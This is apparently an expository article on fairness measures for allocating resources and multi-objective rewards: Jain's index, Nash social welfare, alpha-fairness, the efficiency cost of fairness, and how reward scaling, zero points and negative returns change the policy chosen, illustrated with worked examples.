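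The index and the average logarithm agree closely near equality because both fall as the CV rises. When the total is fixed and returns are nearly equal, the index is about 1 − CV², and the average logarithm is about CV²/2 below its maximum. However, an index above 0.8 doesn't ensure agreement, as the case of the 99 people shows. Random division rarely produces such cases. In a large group, shares drawn this way have a standard deviation close to their mean, which puts the index near 0.5. Most of the points above 0.8 must therefore have come from small groups, where one starved user lowers the index much more than in a large group.

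The index can also conflict with max-min welfare, as Legrand and Touati point out. For example, three people might receive either (2, 2, 8) or (1, 5, 6), both of which total 12. Max-min welfare is higher for (2, 2, 8), and so is Nash social welfare, by 32 to 30. But the index is 0.67 for (2, 2, 8) and 0.77 for (1, 5, 6), because most of the inequality in the first vector comes from the person with 8. Reducing that person's return to 6 and raising someone else's to 5 increases the index by more than halving the third person's return decreases it. Legrand and Touati treat this as a flaw, since they regard max-min allocations as fair by definition. Anyone who cares about fairness mainly to protect the worst-off would agree, though someone who cares about equality itself could accept the result.

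### Evenness or harm?

A different objection comes from the field for which Jain, Chiu and Hawe designed the index. Congestion control algorithms decide how fast a computer sends data over a shared link. Developers of a new algorithm often run it against an established one and report Jain's index for the two data rates as evidence that the new algorithm is safe to use. Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Jain's Fairness Index*, argue that this is the wrong test. Suppose two senders share a link of 100 megabits per second, one using the old algorithm and one the new. The index is 0.61 whether the new algorithm gets 90 and the old one 10, or the reverse, but in the reverse case the only person who suffers is the one who chose to switch.

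Ware and colleagues propose measuring harm instead. For a quantity such as throughput, where more is better, harm is the fraction of its solo performance that a connection loses when a competitor arrives. If a video call has 15 megabits per second on its own and 10 after a flatmate starts a large download, the harm is a third. They would allow a new algorithm that harms existing connections no more than those connections already harm each other. This rule is hard to make precise. If the limit were the worst harm that any existing traffic causes, one rare, extreme case would justify starving everyone. If each type of traffic could cause only as much harm as the same type causes now, existing imbalances would become permanent. They prefer a symmetric rule, under which a new connection may harm an old one no more than either would harm the other if both used the old algorithm.

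Harm also accounts for how much each connection could use. A connection that never uses more than 10% of a link loses nothing when another takes the remaining 90%, yet the index of their data rates is again 0.61. Jain, Chiu and Hawe's partial answer is to apply the index to the fraction of demand that each user receives. If the second connection wanted the whole link, the two receive 1 and 0.9 of their demand, and the index is 0.997.

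The objection about direction is harder to answer, but it isn't specific to Jain's index. Total reward and Nash social welfare also satisfy anonymity, which is reasonable when a policy serves people who all have the same claim on it. Anonymity is less reasonable when the policy replaces one that some people already depend on. In that case, comparing each person's return before and after the change is more informative than any symmetric score. Similarly, Ware and colleagues object only to using fairness measures as a test for deploying new algorithms on the internet, and accept that such measures have many other practical uses.

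Islam, Hiorth and colleagues (2022), in *Is It Really Necessary to Go Beyond A Fairness Metric*, point out that Jain's index needs only the data rates of the competing connections, while a harm test also needs a baseline. They ran an established algorithm against a new one, then against a copy of itself, and compared how it performed in the two runs. When Cubic, the most widely used algorithm, competed with its predecessor Reno, throughput harm followed much the same pattern as a simple fairness ratio, so the extra runs added little. The patterns differed more when Google's newer BBR competed with Cubic, partly because two Cubic connections don't share a link as evenly as two Reno connections do. On fast links with long delays, BBR was on average 1.6 times as harmful to Cubic as Cubic was to Reno.

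Islam and colleagues concluded that harm is the more useful test for deployment, despite the extra data. Their experiments don't directly test Jain's index, however, because they measured fairness with a ratio that compares the two data rates and shows which is larger. Internet standards now use similar language. In *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms*, Duke and Fairhurst (2025) aim to ensure that new algorithms operate "without harm" and call for tests against existing traffic.

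### Reading the index beside other numbers

These objections don't show that the index describes evenness badly, provided that whoever applies it has decided whose shares to compare and what quantity to measure. Even whose shares to compare can be disputed. If one person opens three connections on a link and another opens one, and all four get equal rates, the index is 1 over connections but 0.8 over people. Floyd reports a related dispute with the engineer Bob Briscoe, who argued that fairness should concern the costs that users impose on each other rather than the rates of single connections. Floyd and Mark Allman replied that equal rates had worked well in practice and were simple to achieve. A designer of a reward function faces the same issue when one person's interests appear as three separate objectives and another's as one.

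Equal shares may also be the wrong target. When one customer pays twice as much as another, Jain, Chiu and Hawe would halve the first customer's share before computing the index, so that the index is 1 when that customer gets two-thirds of the resource. *Restoring Power Fairly* (2026), a study of repairing electricity grids after disasters, adapts the index to need in a similar way. One version uses the average fraction of demand that the grid meets at each connection point. Another multiplies the unmet fraction by a score for the vulnerability of the people there, and equals 1 when places that are twice as vulnerable have half the unmet fraction. Switching from met to unmet demand changes the index even without the vulnerability scores. If two places receive 90% and 80% of their demand, the index is 0.997 for met demand and 0.9 for unmet demand.

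*Restoring Power Fairly* reports these indices beside measures based on the worst-served connection point, which is useful because total reward and the index don't always determine the individual returns. With two objectives they do, apart from which return belongs to which objective. The returns are the mean times 1 + CV and the mean times 1 − CV, where CV is the coefficient of variation. For instance, a total of 5 and an index of 25/34 imply a CV of 0.6 and returns of 4 and 1. With three objectives, different sets of returns can have the same total and index. The vectors (2, 2, 8) and (6, 6, 0) both have a total of 12 and an index of 2/3, but the second leaves one objective with a return of 0. Either the lowest return or the product of the returns distinguishes them.

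## How much total reward does fairness cost?

In the two-action problem, a policy that takes action A with probability x has a total reward of 4 + x, so taking A less often lowers the total. The table compares the utilitarian policy with the Nash-optimal policy and the only policy whose Jain's index is 1.

| Policy | Probability of A | Returns | Total reward | Nash social welfare | Jain's index |
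|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | (1, 4) | 5 | 4 | 0.735 |
| Nash-optimal | 7/12 | (1.833, 2.75) | 4.583 | 5.04 | 0.962 |
| Equal returns | 0.4 | (2.2, 2.2) | 4.4 | 4.84 | 1 |

The total return is 8.3% below the utilitarian total under the Nash-optimal policy and 12% below it under the equal-returns policy. But the first objective's return rises from 1 under the utilitarian policy to 1.833 under the Nash-optimal policy and 2.2 under the equal-returns policy. The equal-returns policy is also the max-min policy here, because one return falls and the other rises as x grows, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal.

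Fairness does not have to reduce total reward if reward can be transferred between objectives afterwards. Always taking A and then moving 1.5 units from the second objective to the first leaves 2.5 for each, which is better for both than 2.2. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, study problems where such transfers are impossible. One example is deciding which patients receive donated organs, since a patient cannot give someone else some of the extra years of life that a transplant brings.

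### A dial from the total to the minimum

Total reward and max-min welfare are the two ends of a family of criteria called alpha-fairness, and Nash social welfare lies between them. For any α of zero or more except 1, the score of a return vector is

(R₁^(1−α) + … + Rₙ^(1−α)) / (1 − α),

and for α = 1 it is log R₁ + … + log Rₙ. Setting α to 0 gives total reward, and very large values approach max-min welfare. At α = 2, the criterion minimises the sum of 1/Rᵢ. *A Mood Value for Fair Resource Allocations* describes this as minimising total potential delay, since 1/Rᵢ is the time needed to send one unit of data at rate Rᵢ.

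The power mean with exponent p = 1 − α ranks positive returns in the same order as α-fairness, with the advantage that it is in the same units as the returns. The power mean of (1, 4) is 2.5 at α = 0, 2 at α = 1 and 1.6 at α = 2, and it approaches 1 as α grows.

*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) interprets α through an exchange rate. If one person has a return of Rᵢ and another has a higher return of Rⱼ, a small gain for the first offsets a loss (Rⱼ/Rᵢ)^α times as large for the second. When two objectives have returns of 1 and 4, a small gain for the first offsets an equal loss for the second at α = 0, a loss four times as large at α = 1, and a loss sixteen times as large at α = 2.

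In the running example, each unit that the first objective gains reduces the second by 1.5 units. The best policy therefore has (R₂/R₁)^α = 1.5, if such a policy exists. At α = 0.5, the second return is 2.25 times the first, and the policy loses 4.7% of the total reward. At α = 1, the ratio is 1.5 and the loss is 8.3%. At α = 2, the ratio is 1.22 and the loss is 10.2%. Below about α = 0.29, the best policy is still to take A every time, because the exchange rate (R₂/R₁)^α is less than 1.5 even at (1, 4). A small increase in α may therefore leave the policy unchanged.

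*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Energy Resource Allocations* (2024) presents α as a setting that a company pooling its customers' energy can tune, with higher values moving the solution along the Pareto front towards max-min welfare. The company must still choose a value, and Chen and Hooker (2021), in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, consider it unclear how to interpret α in practice. The axioms behind the Nash product favour α = 1, but only if one accepts that ratios are all that matter.

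The exchange rate can help in choosing α. Someone who would take up to three units from one person to give one unit to someone with half as much should choose α = log₂ 3, or about 1.58. The same α would justify taking up to about 38 units from a person with ten times as much. If they find that excessive, no single α matches their view exactly.

### Limits on the loss

Bertsimas and colleagues worked out how much of the total alpha-fairness can cost in the worst case. They assume that the attainable return vectors form a closed, bounded and convex set, which random policies make possible, and that the best attainable return is the same for every objective. For n objectives, the fraction of the total lost is then at most

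1 − min (x^(1+1/α) + n − x) / (x^(1+1/α) + (n − x)x),

where the minimum is over all x from 1 to n. The formula becomes much simpler in the two cases that the same researchers had already solved separately in 2011:

- At α = 1, the ratio is (x + n/x − 1)/n. It is smallest at x = √n, so Nash social welfare loses at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n.
- As α grows without limit, the ratio approaches n / (x(n + 1 − x)). It is smallest at x = (n + 1)/2, so max-min welfare loses at most 1 − 4n/(n + 1)².

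| Number of objectives | Largest loss at α = 0.5 | Largest loss under Nash social welfare | Largest loss under max-min welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8% | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 22.1% | 30.6% | 44.4% |
| 10 | 33.7% | 46.8% | 66.9% |

A small network shows where such losses come from. Suppose five users share three links, each with a capacity of 1. Three short-distance users each use a different link, and two long-distance users each use all three. Giving a long-distance user one unit takes one unit from each short-distance user. Total reward is highest, at 3, when the short-distance users get everything. Max-min welfare gives all five users 1/3, so the total falls to 5/3, a loss of 44.4%, which is exactly the limit in the table. Nash social welfare gives each short-distance user 3/5 and each long-distance user 1/5, for a total of 2.2 and a loss of 26.7%.

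With two links, two short-distance users and three long-distance users, the loss under Nash social welfare is 30%, close to its limit of 30.6%. Bertsimas and colleagues constructed similar examples for many values of n and α, and the losses fell short of the limits by 0.005 on average and by 0.023 at most. The limits therefore can't be made much tighter without more information about the problem.

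The losses can be very large when there are many objectives. With 100 objectives, Nash social welfare may keep only 19% of the total reward and max-min welfare only 4%. In the worst case with n objectives, alpha-fairness keeps a fraction of the total that shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(α+1)), which is 1/√n for α = 1.

Bertsimas and colleagues also examined the opposite loss, which is how far the lowest return can fall below its max-min value. In the worst case, the fraction of that value that remains shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/α). For α = 1 this is 1/n, in line with Mandal and Gan's guarantee for Nash-optimal policies. Raising α to 2 improves it to 1/√n, but the guaranteed fraction of the total then shrinks faster, as n^(−2/3) instead of n^(−1/2).

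The running example's max-min policy loses 12% of the total, which is more than the 11.1% limit for two objectives. That limit does not apply here because the theorem requires the best attainable returns to be equal, and in the example they are 3 and 4. A more general version of the theorem uses the ratio of the highest to the lowest best return. For the example's ratio of 4/3, the limits are 15.0% under Nash social welfare and 20.7% under max-min welfare, and the example's losses are well below both.

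Another option is to divide each return by its maximum, which makes both best returns 1. The Nash-optimal policy stays the same, but it now loses only 2.6% of the total. Max-min welfare selects a different policy, with x = 9/17, and loses 2.9%. Only the scale of the returns has changed, so a claim such as "fairness reduces total reward by 8%" means little without a reason to add the returns in their given units. The limits also describe the worst cases the assumptions allow, so finding out what a learned policy actually loses requires experiments.

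### A floor under the index

Instead of choosing α, a designer can maximise total reward among the policies whose Jain's fairness index is at least some number c. Chen and Hooker point out that any welfare measure can serve as a constraint in this way. Jain's index is especially convenient because the condition

(R₁ + … + Rₙ)² ≥ c × n × (R₁² + … + Rₙ²)

becomes, after taking square roots,

√(cn) × √(R₁² + … + Rₙ²) ≤ R₁ + … + Rₙ.

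The second square root on the left is the length of the return vector. The length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths, so any mixture of two return vectors that meet the condition also meets it. The vectors that meet it form a cone around the line on which all returns are equal. The index is the squared cosine of the angle between the return vector and that line, so an index of at least 0.9 means an angle of at most 18.4 degrees.

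Sundar, Deka and Bent (2024), in *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems*, stress that standard software handles this type of constraint, known as a second-order cone constraint, and that adding it to a convex problem leaves the problem convex. This also helps with policies, because average returns are linear in the occupancy measure. To preserve convexity, however, the constraint must require the index to be at least c. Requiring it to equal c would leave only the surface of the cone, and mixtures of points on the surface usually lie inside it.

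With two objectives, the index is 0.9 when one return is twice the other. If c = 0.9 in the running example, the best policy satisfies 1 + 3x = 2(3 − 2x), which gives x = 5/7. The returns are (1.571, 3.143), which total 4.714, a loss of 5.7%.

A floor of 0.99 raises the loss to 10.2%, and a floor of 1 raises it to 12%. The last hundredth of the index therefore loses 1.8% of the utilitarian total, about five times the average loss for each hundredth between 0.735 and 0.9. Near equality, the index falls only with the square of the gap between the returns, so allowing a small gap hardly lowers the index but recovers a noticeable amount of reward. A floor slightly below 1 is a much better choice unless there is a special reason to require exact equality.

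Raising the floor c can never increase the best attainable total reward, because a higher floor leaves fewer policies to choose from. Sundar and colleagues therefore suggest finding a suitable floor by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

### Does alpha-fairness make the best trade?

Wireless network engineers want both a high total data rate and a high Jain's index. A transmitter that maximises the total rate favours nearby users, while one that maximises the lowest rate may use most of its capacity for distant users. In *Optimal tradeoff between efficiency and Jain's fairness index in resource allocation*, Sediq, Gohary and Yanikomeroglu (2012) showed that alpha-fairness is guaranteed to achieve the highest total for a given index only when there are two users. A related patent application, *System and methods to achieve optimum efficiency-jain fairness in wireless systems*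 (2014), describes choosing a value of the index first and then maximising total throughput at that value.

Two users are an exception because their index determines the ratio of the higher return to the lower. As α increases, this ratio moves continuously from its utilitarian value towards 1, so for any given floor, some value of α produces the same policy. In the running example, α = 0.585 has the same effect as a floor of 0.9.

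The correspondence can fail with three users. Suppose a machine has 12 hours to divide among them, and a unit of reward takes one hour for the first user, two for the second and four for the third. Nash social welfare gives each user four hours, for returns of (4, 2, 1), a total of 7 and a Jain index of 0.778. Returns of about (3.77, 2.74, 0.69) also use 12 hours and have the same index, but their total is 7.2. Every other value of α gives a different index, so no value of α achieves this higher total at the same index.

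Gaining the extra 0.2 means cutting the third person's return by nearly a third. The first person also loses a little, and the second gains. By total reward and Jain's index, (4, 2, 1) is an inefficient compromise. But someone who chose alpha-fairness to protect the worst-off has no reason to accept the alternative. The theorem is therefore an argument against alpha-fairness only if the index measures what one cares about.

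### Separating evenness from the total

Despite this disagreement, the two approaches are closely related. Each power mean equals the average return multiplied by an evenness factor, which depends only on each objective's share of the total and is 1 when all returns are equal. For Nash social welfare, the factor is the geometric mean divided by the average. In the running example, always taking A gives an average of 2.5 and an evenness factor of 0.8, for a geometric mean of 2. The Nash-optimal policy gives an average of 2.292 and a factor of 0.98, for a geometric mean of 2.245. Its average is 8.3% lower, but its evenness factor is 22% higher.

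Lan, Kao and colleagues generalized this split in *An axiomatic theory of fairness in network resource allocation* (2010). They used five axioms to construct a family of measures that includes alpha-fairness, Jain's index and entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is). Lan's later encyclopedia article, *Fairness* (2019), writes each member of the family as a power of the total multiplied by a function of the users' shares. That power is zero for Jain's index, so the size of the total has no effect. Alpha-fairness keeps the total in the formula, so increasing any single return improves the score.

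Jain's index can also be written in terms of power means, as the square of the average return divided by the square of the power mean with p = 2, which corresponds to α = −1. Maximising that power mean would favour unequal returns, so it appears in the denominator.

Lan remarks that people often call a higher α fairer without explaining what makes, say, α = 3 fairer than α = 2. The split into an average and an evenness factor gives part of an answer. The average doesn't depend on α, but the evenness factor penalizes uneven returns more as α rises. For (1, 4), it is 0.8 at α = 1, 0.64 at α = 2 and close to 0.4 for very large α. Measures of evenness can also disagree strongly about how much fairer one vector is than another. Lan compares (1, 2, 3) with (1, 10, 100). The lowest return divided by the highest is 0.33 for the first vector and 0.01 for the second, which makes the first 33 times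 as fair. Jain's index is 0.86 for the first and 0.41 for the second, which makes the first only about twice as fair.

### When turning the dial lowers the index

A higher α need not raise Jain's index, because it makes a different evenness factor stricter. Sundar and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulated electricity grid with 14 connection points and 11 customers. They generated 9,765 scenarios in which damage to five power lines forced some cuts in supply. A utilitarian operator would minimise the total power cut. Sundar and colleagues also minimised the p-norm of the cuts, which is the p-th root of the sum of their p-th powers. At p = 1 the p-norm is the total cut, and for very large p it is close to the largest single cut, so p plays much the same role for losses as α does for returns.

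In 7,087 of the scenarios, or about 73%, Jain's index of the cuts did not rise steadily with p. The increase in the total cut also had no clear relationship to p. An operator who raised p to make the cuts fairer could therefore end up with less even cuts.

For example, suppose an operator can impose cuts of (10, 5, 5) or (9, 9, 3) on three customers. At p = 1 the first option is better, because the cuts total 20 instead of 21. At very high p the second is better, because its largest cut is 9 instead of 10. But the second option has a lower Jain's index, 0.86 instead of 0.89, because protecting the worst-hit customer widens the gap between the other two.

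The experiment is weaker evidence about alpha-fairness. Sundar and colleagues report that alpha-fairness behaved similarly, but they don't publish those results. Their formula also puts the cuts directly into a criterion designed for benefits, where larger numbers are better, so it is unclear exactly what they tested. The general warning still holds for returns, because max-min welfare and the index can rank outcomes differently, as they did with (2, 2, 8) and (1, 5, 6).

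The index can also fall because it is computed on a different quantity from the one the dial acts on. *A Mood Value for Fair Resource Allocations* considers three users who want 3, 13 and 2 units of a resource when only 10 are available. Max-min welfare gives them 3, 5 and 2. If the index is computed on the fraction of demand each user receives, it is 0.88 for this division and 1 for a division proportional to demand.

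A floor on the index avoids these surprises, but it may be impossible to meet. In the grid study, every scenario allowed an index of at least 0.42, but a floor of 0.52 could not be met in 813 scenarios, a floor of 0.87 in 1,715, and perfect evenness in 9,131. One reason is that the index compared cuts in absolute amounts of power, so equal cuts could be no larger than the smallest customer's entire demand, even if a large customer could spare far more.

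Where a floor of 0.87 on the fairness index was attainable, meeting it increased the total power cut by at most about 4%. This percentage is relative to the power cut, so the loss relative to the power delivered could be much smaller or larger, depending on how severe the damage was. Because the index measured how evenly the cuts were spread, an operator could meet the floor partly by cutting supply to customers who would otherwise have kept it.

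## What happens when returns are zero, negative or in different units?

In the two-action problem, changing the units of the returns changed the measured loss from fairness but not the Nash-optimal policy. Designers of reward functions also choose where zero lies, for example by giving a walking robot a bonus for every second it stays upright. Both choices are often arbitrary, but they can change which policy is best under some criteria. The table shows the best probability x of taking action A under each criterion.

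| Returns | Nash social welfare | Total reward | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before: (3 − 2x, 1 + 3x) | 0.583 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Objective 1 multiplied by 10 | 0.583 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 added to objective 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 added to both objectives | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Both returns rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | any x | 0.5 |

Multiplying objective 1 by 10 makes the product ten times as large for every policy, so the Nash-optimal policy stays the same. The total becomes 31 − 17x, which is largest at x = 0, so the utilitarian policy switches from always taking A to always taking B. Jain's index is highest where the ratio of the returns is closest to 1, which is now at x = 1, where the returns are 10 and 4.

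Adding 5 to objective 1 raises the total by the same amount for every policy, so the utilitarian policy doesn't change. But the product becomes (8 − 2x)(1 + 3x) = 8 + 22x − 6x², which increases up to x = 1, because giving up two units is a much smaller relative loss for an objective that starts with 8 than for one that starts with 3. The choice of policy therefore depends on the zero point but not the units under Nash social welfare, on the units but not the zero point under total reward, and on both under Jain's index.

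Alpha-fairness shows why changing an objective's units doesn't change which policy maximises the product. Multiplying one return by 10 makes every gain in it ten times as large, which gives the objective more weight when gains are simply added up. But the objective also appears better off, so a criterion that favours the badly off gives those gains less weight. Together, the two effects multiply the objective's weight by 10^(1−α). This factor is 10 for total reward (α = 0) and exactly 1 for Nash social welfare (α = 1), where the effects cancel. At α = 2 it is 1/10, and multiplying objective 1 by 10 moves the best x from 0.49 to 0.99.

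### Who decides where zero is?

In Nash's bargaining problem, the natural zero for each bargainer was what they would get without a deal. In the running example, adding a constant c to objective 1 has the same effect as lowering the first bargainer's fallback by c. The Nash-optimal x becomes (7 + 3c)/12, up to a maximum of 1. Setting c to 1 raises x to 0.833 and lowers the return on objective 1, not counting the constant, from 1.833 to 1.333. If c is 5/3 or more, the policy always takes A.

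Whether this is a mistake depends on what the constant represents. If the first person really receives an extra unit from elsewhere, it makes sense for the policy to do more for the second. If an engineer added the constant to speed up training, the first person loses half a unit for no good reason.

A policy for a dam or a hospital isn't negotiated, so someone has to choose a substitute for Nash's zero, which is what each party gets if negotiations fail. One option is what each person would get without the service. This works well for a taxi company, since without taxis nobody gets a ride. It works less well for a robot's energy use, where the reward is often minus the energy spent. Zero is then the best possible reward, because it means the robot used no energy.

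Another option is to set zero at the returns of the policy in use today. If that policy takes A with probability x₀, switching to probability x changes the returns by −2(x − x₀) and 3(x − x₀). The product of these changes is −6(x − x₀)², which is negative unless x = x₀, so maximizing it keeps the current policy, however lopsided it is. Every policy in this example is Pareto optimal, so no change benefits both objectives. With today's policy as the zero, the product can divide new gains fairly, but it can't correct an existing imbalance if that means lowering either objective's return.

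Mandal and Gan, like many theorists, assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. With a single reward and episodes of fixed length, shifting and rescaling the reward to fit this range doesn't change which policy is best. But when the objective is a product of returns, the shift can change the best policy because it moves the zero point of the returns.

Jain's index has a similar problem. Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*, proved that giving everyone the same extra amount raises the index unless it is already 1. They considered this desirable because they expected people to find an allocation fairer when everyone gets more. Adding 5 to both returns of always taking A turns (1, 4) into (6, 9) and raises the index from 0.735 to 0.962. The policy now meets a floor of 0.9 on the index, although the gap between its returns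 is still 3. The higher index is reasonable if the 5 units are a real benefit, but not if they come only from how someone wrote the reward function.

### One return of zero

A single zero return makes the product zero, so (0, 1) and (0, 100) tie, although the second is better for one objective and no worse for the other. Mandal and Gan list Pareto optimality among the axioms the product satisfies, but it does so only when all returns are positive. Their second axiom also requires positive returns because it divides by them.

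Ties at zero rarely affect the choice of the best policy if only average returns matter, random policies are acceptable and no return is negative. If each objective has a positive return under at least one policy, choosing at random among those policies makes every average return positive. The product is therefore zero for every policy only if some objective's return is zero under all of them, and leaving that objective out of the product solves the problem. Caragiannis and colleagues use a similar rule for goods that cannot be split. They first give something of value to as many people as possible, then maximise the product among those people.

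Zeros cause more trouble during training. As long as a policy's return on even one objective is zero, the product of its returns is zero, however well it does on the others. The score then can't be used to tell which changes are improvements.

### A constant inside the logarithm

A common fix is to add a positive constant to every return before taking logarithms. For example, Fan and colleagues maximise log(R₁ + λ) + … + log(Rₙ + λ), where λ avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

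The constant, c, changes the criterion. In the running example, the best x is (7 + c)/12, up to a maximum of 1. Setting c to 0.01 makes almost no difference, setting it to 1 raises x from 0.583 to 0.667, and setting it to 5 gives the utilitarian policy. When c is much larger than the returns, log(R + c) is approximately log c + R/c, which is linear in R, so maximising the sum of logarithms is almost the same as maximising total reward.

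Adding a tiny constant c to each return avoids this problem, but the size of c then determines how heavily the criterion penalises a return of zero. A programmer may have chosen c only to prevent an error, yet it can change which outcome ranks higher. For returns of (0, 100) and (1, 1), the products are c(100 + c) and (1 + c)², and the first is larger whenever c is above 1/98. The criterion therefore ranks (0, 100) higher at c = 0.02, even though the first objective gets nothing, and ranks (1, 1) higher at c = 0.005.

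The constant also makes units matter again. With c = 1, multiplying objective 1 by 10 moves the best x from 0.667 to 0.442. Changing the unit of all returns together can also change the best policy, because a constant of 1 is large if the returns are in thousands of euros and negligible if they are in cents. Such a change never affects the best policy under the plain product, the total or Jain's index.

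### Returns below zero

The plain product of returns is not a sensible score when returns are negative. It is 6 for (−2, −3) but only 4 for (2, 2), and doubling both losses raises it from 6 to 24. Fan and colleagues treat Nash social welfare as undefined, or as minus infinity, when any return is negative, and consider only policies whose accumulated rewards are all non-negative. This restriction matters even in their taxi simulation, where a correct delivery adds 30 to one objective but an illegal pick-up or drop-off subtracts 10 from every objective.

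Jain's index also fails when returns are negative. It is 1 for both (−2, −2) and (2, 2). For (−1, 1) it is 0, which is below the minimum of 1/2 for two non-negative values. Jain, Chiu and Hawe required non-negative values and said that an extension to negative values was still under investigation.

One way to deal with losses is to shift the returns until they are positive. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) did this in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* to score groups of agents in a game called Escape Room. In the version with five agents, three must pull a lever, losing 1 each, so that the other two can leave through a door and earn 10 each. To compute Nash social welfare, they add 5 to each agent's average return, replace anything still negative with zero, add 1, take the geometric mean and subtract 1. An episode has at most five steps, so an agent can lose at most 5.

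Adding 5 to each return reduces the penalty for inequality. If the same three agents always pull the lever, they average −1 each, the other two average 10, and the score is 6.96. If all five take turns, each averages 3.4 and the score is 8.4, so the group with fixed roles gets 83% of the score of the group that takes turns. Without the added 5, the scores would be 1.61 and 3.4, or 47%, but the three losses would all count as zero, and larger losses would not lower the score.

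In Commons Harvest, another of their games, Mohamed and colleagues use no such shift, although an agent loses 50 when another agent's beam hits it. One type of learner ended with a collective return of −1,935 for seven agents. Negative averages count as zero, so an agent's loss has the same effect on the Nash score whether it is small or in the hundreds.

Another approach is to add a constant to the reward at every step. Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, a replication of Kim and colleagues' work, did this for a simulated mine cart that collects two kinds of ore. The fuel reward ranged from −1 to 0 per step, so they added 1 to it. Suppose one policy's fuel reward averages −0.1 per step and another's −0.2. After the shift, these are 0.9 and 0.8, so doubling the fuel penalty lowers the return by only 11%, and the product puts little weight on saving fuel. When episodes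 can vary in length, the extra unit per step also rewards a policy for taking longer.

Kim and colleagues suggested a different repair in a reply to reviewers, which was to replace the logarithm with a function that also accepts negative numbers:

- g(R) = log R if R is at least 1
- g(R) = 0.5 − 0.5(R − 2)² if R is below 1

At R = 1 the two pieces have the same value, slope and curvature, so they join smoothly. Below 1 the slope is 2 − R, which is 2 at a return of zero and 10 at a return of −8, so gains for worse-off objectives still count for more. But the slope no longer grows without limit as a return falls towards zero, so the function penalises a neglected objective much less than the logarithm does. For example, returns of (0, 100) score 3.1, which is higher than the 2.8 for (4, 4).

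The piecewise function also depends on units. In the running example, no return is below 1, so the best x is still 7/12. If we divide both returns by 10, every return falls on the quadratic piece, and the best policy always takes A.

Adema and colleagues tested the piecewise function on recorded data from Hopper and Walker2d, simulated robots with one and two legs. The robots earn rewards for moving forward and for using little energy, and some of these rewards are negative. Using a corrected version of Kim and colleagues' code, they compared the logarithm on rescaled rewards with both the logarithm and the piecewise function on the original rewards. They trained each version ten times and ran 100 test episodes after each. The piecewise function performed about as well as the logarithm, but the logarithm also worked well on the original rewards.

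The logarithm worked because FairDICE applies it only to an estimate of each objective's average return. Single rewards, or even the returns of whole episodes, can be negative as long as the average is positive. The test therefore provides little evidence about objectives with negative average returns, which the piecewise function was meant to handle. When all the averages are above 1, the two functions are identical.

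### Rescaling rewards to run from 0 to 1

Min-max rescaling subtracts the lowest value from each reward and divides by the difference between the highest and lowest. In the running example, it turns the returns into (1 − x, x). Their product is largest at x = 0.5, where the original returns are (2, 2.5). Their total is 1 for every x, so total reward can no longer be used to rank the policies.

Min-max rescaling subtracts each objective's lowest value and divides by its range. The division doesn't affect the Nash-optimal policy, but the subtraction does, because it moves each objective's zero to its worst outcome. That might be a sensible zero if a bargainer would get the worst outcome without a deal, but people usually rescale for numerical convenience. Kim and colleagues' code rescales using the lowest and highest rewards in the dataset, and their method's benchmark scores also use rescaled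 rewards.

When the limits come from a dataset, actions that no good policy would take can affect the result. Suppose the data for the two-action problem include a third action, C, that gives rewards of (0, 0). The lowest reward for each objective is now 0, so rescaling only divides the returns by 3 and 4. The Nash-optimal x goes back from 0.5 to 0.583, and the utilitarian criterion, which had rated every x equally, now favors always taking A. Rescaling this way violates Nash's condition that ruling out deals nobody would have chosen should not change the solution.

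Adema and colleagues note that the rescaling limits differ between datasets made by expert policies and those made by noisier, amateur ones. The same behaviour can therefore get different rescaled scores. Rescaling each step's reward also adds a constant to every step, so a robot that falls over early misses out on this constant for all the remaining steps. In Hopper, where an episode can end before the 500-step limit, rescaling may thus change how much staying upright is worth relative to moving fast or saving energy.

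### Is it good to ignore units?

Fan and colleagues regard scale invariance as a practical advantage because designers don't have to adjust the relative sizes of the rewards. They tested this in a small grid world where an agent collects gold, gems and swords. When each item was worth 10, an agent trained to maximise Nash social welfare collected a balanced mix, while one that used linear weighting tended to neglect swords. When they raised the value of swords to 50, the linear agent switched to collecting them and ignored gems, but the Nash agent's mix stayed roughly the same.

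For an exact optimum, this follows from the algebra. The experiment shows that an approximate learning method, with a constant inside the logarithm, can have the same property in practice. The experiment doesn't show that the linear agent made a mistake. If the agent's owner sells the items and the price of swords has gone up fivefold, collecting more swords is the right response. If only the unit has changed, dividing the weight on swords by five would restore the linear agent's original behaviour. The Nash agent has the advantage when nobody knows which rewards have inflated units.

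Mohamed and colleagues' experiments include a case where a difference in reward scale might reflect a real difference in benefit. In the game Clean Up, five agents eat apples, which grow only if someone cleans a river. In one test, two of the agents received 2 units of reward per apple instead of 1. Under every learning method, those two ate about as many apples as the others and so ended with about twice the return. If all five eat the same number of apples, Jain's index is 1 when calculated from apples but 0.89 when calculated from reward. If the higher reward means that the two agents really benefit twice as much, a utilitarian would give them more apples, and someone who wants equal returns would give them fewer. The product of returns ranks policies the same way whether or not the two agents' returns are doubled, since doubling them multiplies the product by 4 for every policy.

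This indifference to scale is harder to defend when one objective is trivial and another is vital. Suppose objective 1 in the running example is how quiet a hospital's delivery robots are, and objective 2 is how quickly they bring urgent medicines. A designer might try to make quietness matter less by dividing its rewards by a thousand. The Nash-optimal policy would still take A with probability 7/12, so quietness would have as much influence as before.

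The usual reply is to express importance through exponents. Instead of R₁ × R₂, the designer maximises R₁ to the power w₁ times R₂ to the power w₂, which is equivalent to maximising w₁ log R₁ + w₂ log R₂. If the weights sum to 1, the best x is (9 − 11w₁)/6 when this is between 0 and 1. As w₁ rises from 3/11 to 9/11, x falls steadily from 1 to 0, so the designer can select any policy in between, which linear weighting cannot do. For example, setting w₁ = 0.6 selects the equal-returns policy.

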